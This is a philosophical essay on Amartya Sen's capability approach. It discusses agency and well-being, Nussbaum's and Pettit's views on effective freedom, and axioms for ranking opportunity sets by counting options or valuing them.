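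It is less clear who decides whether a reason is good enough. If the person herself decides, the condition excludes little beyond cravings and whims. Keleher lists the demise of one's enemies among the goals a person might have, and a vindictive person could endorse that goal after years of careful thought. If other people decide, they can exclude revenge, but they may also exclude a religious vow that they find pointless. Sen leans towards letting the person decide. He expects her to be disciplined about it, but he still considers how she uses her agency to be, in an important sense, "a matter for oneself to judge".

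Philosophers have a similar dispute about capabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), some count only valuable doings and beings as capabilities, while others include bad and neutral ones. The second group points out that anyone studying domestic violence has to ask whether husbands are able to be violent. They are right, because an account of a wife's situation is incomplete if it leaves out what her husband could do to her with impunity.

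We can treat agency freedom in the same way. How much of it a person has depends on her own considered goals, and whether anyone should help her achieve them is a separate question. On this view, a man who wants to ruin his rival gains agency freedom when he acquires the means to do it, even though others have good reason to take those means away. This fits Sen's remark about judging for oneself, though it makes the words "reason to value" less demanding than they sound.

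### What other people owe

A poor man might be willing to go hungry to pay for a statue of a hero he admires. Sen uses a case like this in *Inequality Reexamined* to argue that society may have a special responsibility to make sure that nobody starves, without having an equal responsibility for people's other goals. He argues that this holds even if the man himself thinks the statue is more important than food. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon had made much the same argument in 1975 about a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god.

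There are good reasons not to let the man's own ranking determine what he can claim from others, even though overruling it may seem disrespectful. Agency goals can be of any kind and cost any amount, so if everyone had an equal claim to help with whatever mattered most to them, people with grand ambitions would be entitled to far more than people with modest ones. Taxpayers would also have to pay for statues of men they despise. But people can recognize hunger as bad whatever they think of each other's heroes.

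These reasons concern help rather than permission. Keleher writes that agency and well-being both call for respect, often in the form of aid or protection. The man has a weak claim to public money for his statue, but a much stronger claim that nobody should smash it. If the government gives him enough money for food and he spends it on marble, it has arguably done what it owed him, since he was free to eat. If officials force-fed him, they would raise his well-being achievement by overriding his agency.

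On Sen's view, others may owe the nurse little on account of her goal and still owe a great deal to the people it would protect. One might object that this puts generous goals on a level with eccentric ones, since the pesticide ban will save farm workers from poisoning, which surely matters more than one nurse's back. But the legislature's main reason to pass the ban is the farm workers' well-being, and this reason would be just as strong if the nurse lost interest.

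A more serious difficulty is that a person's other goals can become part of her well-being. Keleher notes that, for Sen, a person's well-being may rise when she learns of a peace agreement in a distant country, because the news makes her happier. The man with the statue could then argue that his well-being depends on it because he will be miserable without it, and this claim would be stronger the more fanatical he was.

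Sen defines a person's standard of living more narrowly than her well-being. It covers only the parts of her well-being that come from her own life, such as nutrition and health, and leaves out any satisfaction she gets from the success of her aims for other people. The philosopher David Crocker pictures the three concepts as concentric circles, with agency on the outside, well-being within it and the standard of living at the centre. The picture is slightly misleading because, as Crocker acknowledges, people neither choose nor control much of what affects their well-being. But it suggests a better rule about what others owe. A person's claim to help seems to depend more on her standard of living than on her well-being as a whole, so disappointment about a statue would presumably not add to that claim.

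Officials could easily abuse such a rule by feeding and housing people while ignoring everything else they care about. Hicks reports Sen's contrast between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, whom others act on for her benefit. Sen wants institutions to treat people as agents, so he cannot mean that they should promote only well-being. He makes the more limited claim that when people need help from others, relieving their hunger and illness can take priority over their other goals.

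### Nussbaum's simpler scheme

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, thinks the approach does not need the distinction between agency and well-being. She keeps the distinction between capability and functioning, which she holds can express everything important in the other one. In Keleher's reconstruction of this view, agency freedom becomes part of capability, because someone who is able to do a thing can decide whether to do it. Agency achievements become the functionings that a person chooses and freely achieves, as opposed to passive ones such as digesting food.

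Nussbaum also worries about the word "well-being". Utilitarians often use it for a passive state of satisfaction, so readers may suppose that all the activity in Sen's theory belongs to agency. Keleher answers that philosophy is full of technical terms that need explaining, so the risk of confusion is not a sufficient reason to abandon this one. She is right. Other readers have, perhaps mistakenly, thought Sen puts too much emphasis on activity. Pettit (2001) discusses G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen has an "athletic" image of the person, as if a life were valuable only so far as people actively chose most of what it contained. Separating agency from well-being gives Sen part of an answer to Cohen. A sick woman whose friends look after her can be warm, well fed and free from pain without having done much to make herself so. Cohen could reply that Sen also counts choosing as part of well-being,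 but it is only one part among many.

Nussbaum's claim that the simpler scheme loses nothing is harder to defend. In Nussbaum's terms, the picnicker has gained the capability to save a man and lost the capability to eat her lunch in peace. This is accurate, but it leaves out that the rescue made the picnicker's own life worse. To say that, we need Sen's distinction between the capabilities that contribute to her well-being and those that serve her other goals.

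The simpler scheme also changes the meaning of the capability approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the approach partly by the claim that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance. Many people could accept this about the freedom to be healthy or educated. If "capability" covers the freedom to achieve goals of every kind, the claim also applies to the freedom to put up statues, which makes it much less plausible.

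Agency achievement fits the scheme even less well. The nurse's testimony is one of her functionings, because it is something she does, but the ban is not, and neither is the health of farm workers she will never meet. If the legislature passed the ban a week after her death, her campaign would have succeeded without adding anything to what she did or was. Crocker also keeps agency achievements separate from functionings, because he regards functionings strictly as achievements of well-being. Keleher says Sen doesn't share this view, but a list of the nurse's functionings would still leave out the result she cared about most.

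Nussbaum has a better defence, which is that her project does not need the distinction. She proposes a list of central capabilities whose underlying principles every constitution should guarantee, and this list already identifies what governments must secure. Because it includes adequate nourishment but not statues, she can explain why the poor man has a claim to food and not to a statue without deciding which of the two belongs to his well-being. Her list also covers the ability to reflect on one's life and choose how to live, so it protects a good deal of agency too. This seems enough for writing a constitution, but not for judging whether someone who has everything on the list is sacrificing herself for others.

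Crocker suspects that the disagreement goes deeper and that the structure of Nussbaum's theory forces her to reject the distinction, because the philosopher proposes an ideal of human flourishing and citizens decide only how to specify and implement it. Sen leaves the choice and weighting of capabilities to democratic discussion. Keleher replies that Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision, has changed it after years of discussion across cultures, and would leave people free not to use the capabilities on it. This answers the charge that the list is a fixed decree, but a constitution usually puts some questions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, so Sen still leaves more for citizens to decide.

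Keleher concludes that Sen and Nussbaum agree on the fundamentals, because both understand empowerment as agency together with the expansion of people's capabilities. She is convincing about what they value. Nussbaum writes that people are sources of agency with their own plans to make and lives to live, which Sen could have written. But Nussbaum denies that we need to distinguish agency from well-being, and showing that both philosophers care about both doesn't show whether she is right. A minister who wanted to empower the nurse, and could afford either another place at the clinic or a second round of hearings, would still have to ask which would make the nurse's life better and which would do more for the goals she valued most.

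## Getting what one would choose without choosing it oneself

The nurse testified against the pesticide, but it was the legislature that banned it. Most people's goals depend in this way on what others do, so we need to know when someone who gets what she wants through other people is free and when she is merely lucky.

Sen separates two kinds of power over a result. A person has control freedom when she makes the decision herself. She has effective freedom when she gets what she would choose because she would choose it, even if someone else acts.

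### The unconscious patient

Sen defended the second kind in 1983 with the case of an unconscious patient. Her doctors withhold a treatment they know she would refuse, although they think this will reduce her chances of recovery. According to Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Sen thinks the doctors serve her liberty even though she does nothing, and concludes that it is inadequate to see liberty "exclusively in terms of who is exercising control".

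This is persuasive because the doctors are in control whether they follow the patient's wishes or ignore them. If liberty depended only on who was in control, her liberty would be the same either way.

One could reply that the patient exercised control earlier. If she signed a refusal last year, her doctors are carrying out a decision she made. But sometimes doctors have no instructions and have to use a patient's religion or past decisions to work out what she would want. If they get it right and act on it, they still seem to respect her liberty in a way that doctors who never tried would not. Sen's account explains why, since on his view her liberty depends on what she would choose and not only on what she has said. The drawback is that nobody can check a guess about her wishes until she wakes up.

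Sen used the case to defend a theorem he published in 1970 about rules for combining individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. He proved that no rule that works for every set of preferences can both rank one situation above another whenever everyone prefers it and let at least two people be decisive about something in their own personal sphere, such as what they read. Critics objected that being decisive should mean being able to choose, not having society's ranking agree with one's preference. Sen answered that the theorem holds on either reading, and he defended the broader one. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that his defence of the theorem does not work. But we can agree with Sen about the patient whatever we think of the theorem. Even if liberty usually consists in being able to choose, someone has to decide how to treat a woman who can't, and it is hard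 to think of a better guide than her own wishes.

### Success by coincidence

Keleher lists three conditions for effective freedom: the person's goal comes about, the people in control act in line with what she would have chosen, and they do so because she would have chosen it. A man's executors meet all three conditions if they bury him in the family plot and pay for his cousin's education because he requested both in his will, even though he can no longer do anything himself.

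The third condition distinguishes effective freedom from a weaker idea in Sen's *Inequality Reexamined*. In his terms, a person has realized agency success when her goal comes about, whatever part she plays, and instrumental agency success when she helps to bring it about. Keleher imagines wanting peace in two countries and working on the peace process in only one. If the fighting stops in both, she has realized success in both but instrumental success only where she worked. The nurse had instrumental success too, assuming her testimony helped to pass the ban. If she had gone to the clinic and the legislature had passed the ban anyway, she would have had only realized success.

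Keleher thinks realized agency success covers too much. In her example, Alex wants chocolate cake and Bailey bakes it.

| What Bailey does | Realized agency success for Alex? | Effective freedom for Alex? |
|---|---|---|
| Bakes chocolate cake because Alex would choose it | Yes | Yes |
| Bakes it by mistake, to please someone else, or to ruin the diet he thinks Alex is on | Yes | No |
| Makes tiramisu, wrongly believing that Alex would prefer it | No | No |
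| Tries to bake the cake because Alex would choose it, but burns it | No | Perhaps, if Alex also wanted Bailey to make the effort |

Keleher objects to what Sen's concept implies in the second row. Alex gets her cake through Bailey's agency rather than her own, and in one version Bailey is trying to frustrate her. Keleher argues that this may improve Alex's well-being but is not an achievement of her agency, because it doesn't reflect any power she has.

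Sen could reply that people usually care more about results than about their own part in them. Someone who has longed for a war to end will be glad when it does, whoever ended it, and a record of how far she has got what she wanted should include this. But although that is a good reason to keep the record, it does little to justify calling what is recorded a success of her agency. Otherwise, a dictator whose subjects happened to want what he was going to do anyway could claim that they were highly successful agents. Keleher's objection therefore succeeds against the name and how it might be used, though Sen himself distinguishes the two kinds of success.

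Her judgement about the burnt cake is more doubtful. She suggests that Bailey's attempt adds to Alex's agency if Alex's wish is one of his reasons for making it. But if Alex had burnt the cake herself, we wouldn't conclude that she had lacked the freedom to bake one. Whether Bailey's help gives Alex effective freedom seems to depend on how reliably he can bake, not on whether he burns one cake.

The requirement that others act for the right reason is also hard to apply when their motives are mixed. Keleher says that a politician who works for peace only because her oil shares will rise does nothing for her constituents' effective freedom. She adds that the constituents' will need only be one of the politician's motives. But suppose the politician wants both to please her constituents and to make money, and the money alone would have been enough to make her work for peace. The constituents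 would have got peace even if they had wanted war. Another politician might care nothing for her constituents but do whatever the polls favour to keep her seat. Her motive is selfish, yet her constituents have far more power over what she does. How noble a politician's reasons are seems to matter less than whether she would have acted differently if her constituents had wanted something different.

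Even when others act for the right reason, effective freedom can be a poor substitute for control. Suppose the husband who plans every holiday without consulting his wife knows her tastes so well that he always picks the trip she would have picked, and picks it for that reason. She has effective freedom but no control freedom, and the process aspect of her freedom suffers because he makes a decision she could have made. The patient's doctors have to rely on what they know about her, but the husband could ask his wife. She might tell him she wants to go somewhere new, or she might work out what she wants only by thinking about the question.

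She might also be glad to let him do the planning, just as Keleher is glad to let the post office route her letters. In that case, letting him plan is itself her decision.

### Whatever one prefers, and without anyone's favour

Pettit develops Sen's idea into a more demanding account of freedom. He says that a person is free in some matter if her preference about it is decisive, meaning that it determines what happens, whether or not she does the choosing. She must get what she prefers because she prefers it, and getting it for other reasons is not enough, even if it happens regularly. By a preference he means a disposition to choose in a certain way, which someone can have while unconscious.

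This allows for many kinds of helper. A cook might follow his employer's instructions, or he might guess what she likes because she will sack him if he guesses badly. A person can also be in control while doing nothing. A taxi passenger who knows the way may stay silent while the driver takes the right road but would speak up at the first wrong turn. Pettit calls this virtual control. In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), he distinguishes it from active control and argues that the distinction should appeal to Sen.

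Pettit argues that for a preference to be decisive, it must first prevail whatever its content. A person is free to choose between A and B only if she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B. If freedom meant only getting what one prefers, a prisoner who wants to be out of jail could free himself by learning to prefer his cell. This is absurd, because the door would still be locked if he changed his mind.

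Sen accepts this condition, and it helps explain his complaint about the shopper who can buy only the bundle she would have bought anyway. She gets what she prefers, but only because she is lucky enough to prefer the only bundle available.

The second condition is that the preference must not depend on anyone's goodwill. If Natasha can go out or stay in for the evening as she prefers, but only while her guardians feel indulgent, her preference meets the first condition but fails the second. Pettit calls such preferences favour-dependent and denies that they are truly decisive.

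Pettit adds this condition. He writes that Sen does not explicitly mark it, but he believes Sen's reasoning supports it equally well. Pettit defends it with an argument much like the one about the prisoner. Suppose a servant is on bad terms with her masters, who constantly interfere in her life. If dependence on favour didn't matter, she could become free by learning to like them, or by growing more willing to flatter them and hide what she was doing. Pettit finds this as implausible as the idea that the prisoner could become free by coming to like jail.

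The prisoner changes only his own wants, so he can do no more than before. But if the servant's flattery works, her masters stop interfering, and she can go out or stay in as she prefers. She can still complain that she has to humiliate herself to keep these options and that her masters could take them away tomorrow. Both complaints are serious, but she does have more options than before.

Pettit's other example raises the same difficulty. An oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He provides food, hires excellent teachers and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. His subjects are free to refuse any of this. Pettit says that they have good prospects of functioning well but not the capability to do so, because the benefits depend on the ruler's favour. In another version, the subjects can keep the benefits coming by fawning on the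 ruler and his family, which Pettit expects most people to find repellent.

The arrangement is repellent, but Pettit goes too far in denying that the subjects have the capability. A woman who can see a doctor or stay at home has both options today, whoever pays the doctor. Some of the ruler's gifts will also outlast his generosity, since a girl who has learned to read can still read after he loses interest in schools. The subjects seem to have gained a good deal of capability, but they hold it insecurely and on degrading terms. Pettit is right that this gives them a strong reason to want something better than a kind ruler.

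His condition would also rule out some versions of Sen's original case. If the patient's doctors may treat her however they like and happen to be considerate, she depends on their favour much as the ruler's subjects depend on his. A law requiring them to follow her wishes would remove most of this dependence. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees and that how much of it freedom requires is a matter of judgement. So we can say that considerate doctors give the patient effective freedom and that the law would make that freedom more secure.

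Pettit thinks that a secure guarantee of food and health care requires that people also be able to refuse them. Anyone with the power to stop people from opting out could presumably also stop them from opting in, so people would have to stay in that person's favor.

People can be independent of anyone's favour and still be unable to get what they prefer. Suppose a law requires every miller to add a vitamin to flour, and independent courts enforce it against ministers as well as millers. No official could withdraw the requirement on a whim, but shoppers who disliked the vitamin would have trouble avoiding it. We therefore need a reason other than independence to let people refuse.

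### Cohen's charge of athleticism

G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen has an athletic image of the person starts from their agreement that we should pay attention to the states goods produce in people. Food, for example, can make the person who eats it well nourished, which may in turn make her happy. Cohen calls such states "midfare" because they come between having goods and getting utility from them.

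Cohen objects that Sen uses the word "capability" in two senses, sometimes for everything in the middle ground and sometimes only for the freedom to achieve things. An argument for attending to what goods do for people then looks like an argument for a life of active choice. Cohen says this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism and that his use of words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He added that other people's choices can greatly help someone live as she would like.

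The 1987 lecture on freedom of choice supports his point. Sen notes that life expectancy in England and Wales rose by 1.2 years for men and 1.5 for women between 1931 and 1941, but by 6.5 and 7 years in the following decade, despite the war. He credits rationing, the public distribution of food and the National Health Service. New drugs such as penicillin probably helped too, so the figures don't show how much of the gain was due to public provision. Sen counted the added years as an expansion of freedom, even though people owed them largely to the work of officials, farmers and doctors.

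Pettit thinks Cohen wrongly supposed that freedom requires decisive choice, when Sen requires only decisive preference. On Sen's view, citizens can have power over a government without attending meetings. For example, ministers may fear how voters would react, activists may press interests they share with other citizens, or the rules may expose legislators to the harsh effects of their own laws.

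These replies defeat the charge that Sen wants everyone to be constantly active, but not Cohen's narrower point that some benefits have nothing to do with freedom. A newborn is healthier because a nurse has vaccinated him, but he has no view about vaccines for her to follow, so she can't be giving him effective freedom. Sen can still count the baby's health as a functioning, but he can't explain its value by saying that the baby, or anyone acting on the baby's wishes, has exercised a freedom.

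*Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* concedes more to Cohen and defends Sen in another way. It accepts that people can benefit passively but argues that public policy should still aim at freedom and control, because it matters that citizens help achieve their benefits rather than simply receive them. This argument is convincing for a housing scheme, where the tenants have to live with whatever the planners decide, but less so for drinking water, which most people would happily leave to the engineers.

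### Preferences that merely happen to be satisfied

Pettit reports a further complaint from *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, Cohen's (1994) review of *Inequality Reexamined*. Cohen suggests that Sen often finds indirect freedom where a person's preferences merely happen to be satisfied. This is close to Keleher's objection about the cake, but Cohen is criticizing Sen's claims about freedom, not his account of success.

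Cohen's complaint fits some of Sen's wording. In 1983 Sen wrote that social choice theory compares what emerges with what a person would have chosen, whether or not she does the choosing. That comparison alone can't distinguish a cake Bailey bakes for Alex from one he bakes by mistake. But in the book Cohen was reviewing, Sen says that the people in control must act as the person would choose "for that exact reason". The complaint therefore fails against Sen's definition of effective freedom, though some of his examples may not fit that definition.

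Sen wrote in 1983 that police who prevent street crime may serve his liberty well, since he doesn't want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control. Pettit argues that this is more than a coincidence if Sen wants what citizens generally want and the police prevent crime because citizens want them to, so that the public would force them to change if they stopped.

Part of what the police do for Sen doesn't depend on either assumption. Safe streets let him decide whether to walk home at night, which gives him control freedom even if the police don't care what he wants. Similarly, a wartime government that fed people mainly to keep them fit for the war effort still gave them food they could decide to eat. Other people's reasons become important when those people decide the outcome in the person's place, as the doctors do for the unconscious patient.

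The police decide for everyone that crime will be prevented, and here Cohen has a point. If one man came to enjoy street fights and wanted the police to leave him to them, they would intervene anyway. His earlier preference for quiet streets prevailed because his neighbours shared it, so it fails the condition that a decisive preference must prevail whatever its content. Pettit himself calls citizens' power in such cases modest and collective. Citizens together may have effective freedom from street crime, but each gets what he wants only as long as he wants what most people want. The unconscious patient is better placed, because if she had wanted the treatment, her doctors would have given it.

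## Measuring opportunity by counting options or by valuing them

A person is free in some matter only if she would have got the alternative if she had preferred it, so her freedom depends partly on options she never takes. To judge whether one person has more opportunity than another, or whether a new law has widened someone's opportunities, we therefore have to compare whole sets of options. Economists have ranked sets by how good their best option is and by how many options they contain. Both methods give some strange results, and most later proposals try to combine elements of both.

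### Valuing a set by its best option

Standard consumer theory values a set of options by its best member. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate choosing an occupation, who would most like to be a civil engineer. Suppose she rates engineering at 10, teaching at 7 and law at 6. Under the theory, her set has a value of 10 whether all three are open to her or society closes every occupation except engineering to women.

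Sen objects to the same result when the shopper's budget set shrinks to the one bundle she was going to buy. According to Pettit, Sen complained in 1993 that under standard theory, removing every option but the best is "no real loss".

The theory is more reasonable than this makes it sound. Jill will follow only one occupation, so it is natural to value a set by what she will get out of it. This assumes that she chooses for herself and chooses well. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy were choosing for her, she would want the set whose worst option was least bad.

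Foster also shows which principle separates this ranking from its rivals. Under this principle, a set that offers at least as much freedom as each of two others must also offer at least as much as the two combined. Ranking by the best option is the only ranking that satisfies both this principle and some weaker conditions. But anyone who cares about variety should reject the principle. A woman who can only be an engineer may have as much freedom as one who can only teach, and as much as one who can only practise law, but she may still have less than a woman who can choose between teaching and law.

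Sen suggested a way to keep the best-option rule and still record Jill's loss. He writes *x/S* for the act of choosing *x* from the set *S*. If the set shrinks to *T*, Jill still becomes an engineer, but she gets *x/T* instead of *x/S*, and *x/T* may be worth less to her.

This creates a problem for economic theory. A standard test of consistency requires that someone who chooses *x* from a set also choose it from any subset that contains it. If *x/S* and *x/T* are different things, nobody can fail the test, as Sen accepts. The notation also doesn't show how much less *x/T* is worth than *x/S*, which requires some way to compare *S* with *T*.

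### The case for counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu propose three axioms for a measure of freedom that ignores what freedom helps people to get. Let *A* ≽ *B* mean that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* that it offers more, and *A* ~ *B* that they offer the same amount.

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom: {*x*} ~ {*y*} for every *x* and *y*.
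2. Two options offer more freedom than either alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* and *y* are different.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, doesn't affect how they compare. If *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*. These assumptions involve the number of options only in the smallest cases. Yet the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks sets by how many options they contain, so that *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *A* has at least as many members as *B*.

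To see why, we can compare two sets of jobs open to Jill, one containing engineering and teaching, the other guarding a quarry and sorting rubbish. By the first axiom, engineering alone offers as much freedom as guarding alone. If we add teaching to both, then {engineering, teaching} ~ {guarding, teaching} by the third axiom. Teaching alone also offers as much freedom as sorting alone, by the first axiom. If we add guarding to both, then {guarding, teaching} ~ {guarding, sorting}, again by the third axiom. By transitivity, {engineering, teaching} ~ {guarding, sorting}.

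We have replaced the members of Jill's set one at a time, and no replacement changed how much freedom it offered. The same procedure can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of equal size must offer the same amount of freedom.

We still have to show that larger sets rank above smaller ones. The second axiom says that {guarding, sorting} ≻ {guarding}. By the third, we can add the same options to both sides without changing the ranking, so adding an option to any set increases freedom. If *A* has more members than *B*, we can remove members of *A* until the remaining set is the same size as *B*. That smaller set ties with *B*, and *A* ranks above it, so *A* ranks above *B*.

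The theorem implies that Jill has more freedom if she can choose between guarding a quarry and sorting rubbish than if she can only be an engineer. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a naive principle. Their result is interesting because if we reject the conclusion, we have to say which axiom is false.

Foster weakens the axioms in turn to find which one is responsible. If we say only that a second option never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which every set offers the same freedom. If we also weaken the third axiom, so that adding an option to both sets can turn a difference into a tie, we get rankings that count options up to some limit and then stop. A ranking with a limit of five would treat a sixth brand of toothpaste as no gain. That is sensible for toothpaste, but such a ranking still can't distinguish engineering from sorting rubbish, and only the first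 axiom prevents it from doing so.

The first axiom has some plausibility as a claim about freedom of choice, because a person with one option has no choice to make, however attractive the option is. But it is a poor account of her opportunities. A woman who can only be an engineer is able to achieve something she values, while a woman who can only sort rubbish may not be able to.

### Three excellent options and three dreadful ones

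Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). In his example, as Foster presents it, a person regards the options in one set as "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and those in another as "bad", "awful" and "dismal". If we measure freedom by counting options, the two sets offer equal freedom. Sen disagrees because he thinks we can't judge how much opportunity a set gives someone without considering what she thinks of its options.

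Sen is surely right that opportunity depends on the value of the options and not just their number. If an employer replaced three excellent positions with three dreadful ones, his workers would have less opportunity even though they could still choose among three.

Foster describes a rule Sen proposed in 1991 that considers more than the best option in each set. Under this rule, *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B* if we can pair every option in *B* with a different option in *A* that is at least as good. The excellent set ranks above the dreadful one because we can pair each dreadful option with a better one, such as "bad" with "great". But the rule doesn't rank engineering alone against the choice between guarding and sorting, because engineering can be paired with only one of the two bad jobs.

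These gaps are less of a problem than they may seem. Foster calculates that when a person has a strict ranking of five options, the rule leaves about 15 percent of comparisons between sets undecided. Leaving some comparisons of people's opportunity undecided seems better than adopting a rule that always gives an answer, but sometimes an absurd one.

A more awkward feature of the 1991 rule is that adding a dreadful option still increases freedom. Jill would be freer if she could be an engineer or sort rubbish than if she could only be an engineer. Sen later counted a set as offering strictly more freedom only if it did better at every point in the comparison, including the best option. Adding the rubbish job then no longer gives Jill strictly more freedom, but losing a good second choice is also no longer enough to show that she has strictly less.

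### Carter's defence of a value-free measure

The philosopher Ian Carter thinks we should measure how much freedom someone has without evaluating her options. In *Interpersonal comparisons of freedom*, Carter (1995) distinguishes between saying that someone is free to do a particular thing, such as cross a border, and saying that she has a certain amount of freedom overall. Many authors treat the first kind of statement as purely factual but base the second partly on value judgments. According to Carter, this creates grave problems when we compare one person's freedom with another's.

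Suppose a pious woman may worship but not travel, and an atheist woman may travel but not worship. If we weigh each woman's options by her own values, we may find that both are very free. If they swap values, both count as unfree, even though the law still allows each the same options. If we instead use a single set of values for everyone, we have to decide whose values to use.

The philosopher Michael Garnett describes a distinction of Carter's that helps explain why one might want a value-free measure. A liberty's specific value is its value as the liberty to do a particular thing, such as practising a religion, while its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty. If freedom has non-specific value, we have a reason to want more of it that doesn't depend on which options it contains. For example, people may not know which of their liberties will matter, or they may learn by trying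 things that looked unpromising.

A follower of Carter could therefore say that the woman with three dreadful options is as free as the woman with three excellent ones, but that her freedom is much less valuable. He could agree with Sen that she is worse off and disagree only about whether she is less free.

Sen answered a criticism from Carter in 1996. Pettit reports that Sen argued forcefully that how *good* it is to be free to choose between A and B depends on how one values A and B. This is true, but it doesn't show that how *much* freedom one has depends on those values. Sen himself separated the two questions when he discussed the shopper.

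Sen's better answer is that no count is as free of values as it looks. Someone who can walk to a shop can walk on either side of the road and at many speeds, so we could describe her as having one option or thousands. In 1979, the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Few people worship in public, while city dwellers stop at lights several times a day. Taylor suggested that Albania might therefore restrict fewer acts, but nobody takes this as evidence that Albanians were freer.

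A defender of counting can reply that a regime that closes churches also tends to stop people from travelling, publishing and meeting, so it probably prevents many more acts than traffic lights do. Counting may then give the right verdict about Albania, but the reason seems strange, because the ban on religion matters only as a small part of a large total.

The disagreement seems to be partly about what to measure. Sen usually asks what a person is able to achieve that she has reason to value, and we can't answer that question with a value-free measure. Such a measure might still be useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a government that claims to remove only worthless options is removing a great many of them.

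### Keeping options open for uncertain tastes

An unchosen option can be valuable to someone who doesn't yet know what she will want. In 1979, the economist David Kreps used this idea to explain why people prefer flexibility. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, applied it to freedom in 1995. According to Foster, Arrow thought that any notion of freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences".

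In Arrow's model, a person first gets a set of options, then discovers which of several possible tastes she has, and then chooses. The value of a set *A* is the sum, over all her possible tastes, of *pⱼ* × max *uⱼ*(*a*), where *pⱼ* is the probability of taste *j* and max *uⱼ*(*a*) is the value of the best option in *A* under that taste.

Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on others she wants the reverse. Three of the films she might see have these values for her:

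| Film | On a dancing night | On a fighting night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

If the two moods are equally likely, each film alone has a value of 0. A cinema that shows both the dancing film and the fighting film is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4, because she can pick whichever suits her mood. If it also shows the balanced film, the value is still 4, because she would never choose that film when the others were available. The second film therefore adds 4 and the third adds nothing, a difference we would not find by counting films or by assuming she has a single fixed preference.

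The value of an extra option depends on how unsure Kamala is about what she will want. If she is 90 percent sure that she will want dancing, the dancing film alone is worth 4, and adding the fighting film raises the total only to 4.8. If she is certain, the fighting film adds nothing, and we are back to ranking sets by their best option.

The timing of her choice also matters. Suppose she must book a film before she knows her mood. Foster describes an example of Sen's in which a cautious person picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. If she chose this way, she would book the balanced film, whose value to her never falls below 0, so she would be worse off if the cinema dropped it.

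Arrow's method needs probabilities and values that we can compare across moods. If we doubled all the values for fighting nights, the fighting film alone would be worth 1.5 and the dancing film alone −2.5, though Kamala's ranking of the films in each mood would not change. Foster suggests a more cautious rule, under which one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every taste. By this rule, the dancing and fighting films together offer more freedom than the balanced film alone, because 5 and 3 are both greater than 0. The rule doesn't rank the dancing film against the fighting film, because each is better on some nights. It agrees with Arrow's method whenever Arrow's method would give the same ranking for all possible probabilities.

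Arrow would reject it because he thought a usable concept of freedom must rank every pair of sets. But the extra rankings are only as reliable as the numbers used to produce them, and we seldom know how likely someone is to change her mind about her career or her religion.

Flexibility explains why Jill would want to keep the option of teaching if she thought she might come to prefer it. But if she has wanted to be an engineer since she was six and has no doubt that she always will, flexibility doesn't explain why she has lost anything, and Arrow's method, like standard theory, records no loss.

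### Options that a reasonable person might choose

We could record the loss by asking what a reasonable person in Jill's position might want, whether or not Jill ever wants it. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested something like this in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu took up the idea in 1998. In the simplest version, an option counts only if someone with reasonable preferences would choose it from the set. A reasonable woman might well prefer teaching to engineering, so when society bars Jill from teaching, her freedom falls from two to one. Letting her sort rubbish as a third option would not add to her freedom, because no reasonable person would prefer it to engineering.

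Yet this version gives the wrong result for Sen's two sets. Suppose reasonable people disagree about how to rank the three excellent options, and about how to rank the three dreadful ones, but all prefer any excellent option to any dreadful one. Someone who had to choose between "bad", "awful" and "dismal" could reasonably choose any of them, so all three count, just as all three excellent options do, and the two sets tie.

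Foster has a measure that avoids this. He adds to a set every outside option that a person could never regret lacking, because under every preference in question the set already contains something at least as good. He then counts the enlarged set. One excellent option makes all three dreadful ones redundant, so by itself it scores 4. If only those six options exist, the measures compare as follows:

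| Set | Number of options | Options that some reasonable preference would choose from the set | Foster's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One excellent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Three dreadful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One excellent, three dreadful | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Two excellent, one dreadful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Three excellent | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Foster's count ranks these sets sensibly, but we shouldn't read the numbers as amounts of freedom. If somebody invented ten more dreadful jobs, everyone with an excellent option would score ten points higher without gaining any option they might want.

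Foster's measure also connects the two methods we began with. If we consider only one preference, it ranks sets by their best option, as standard theory does. If we consider every logically possible preference, however bizarre, no option ever makes another redundant, so the measure just counts options, as Pattanaik and Xu do. The two sides can therefore be seen as disagreeing about how many preferences to consider, and both positions look extreme.

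It is hard to say which preferences are reasonable. If we admit too many, we count options that nobody would miss, but if we admit too few, we overlook what unusual people care about. A government could then close a contemplative monastery without reducing anyone's measured freedom. In Foster's story about Jill, a society removes engineering from her choices because it considers the work inappropriate for women. Officials there would presumably say that no reasonable woman wants to be an engineer, and Jill's measured freedom would stay the same.

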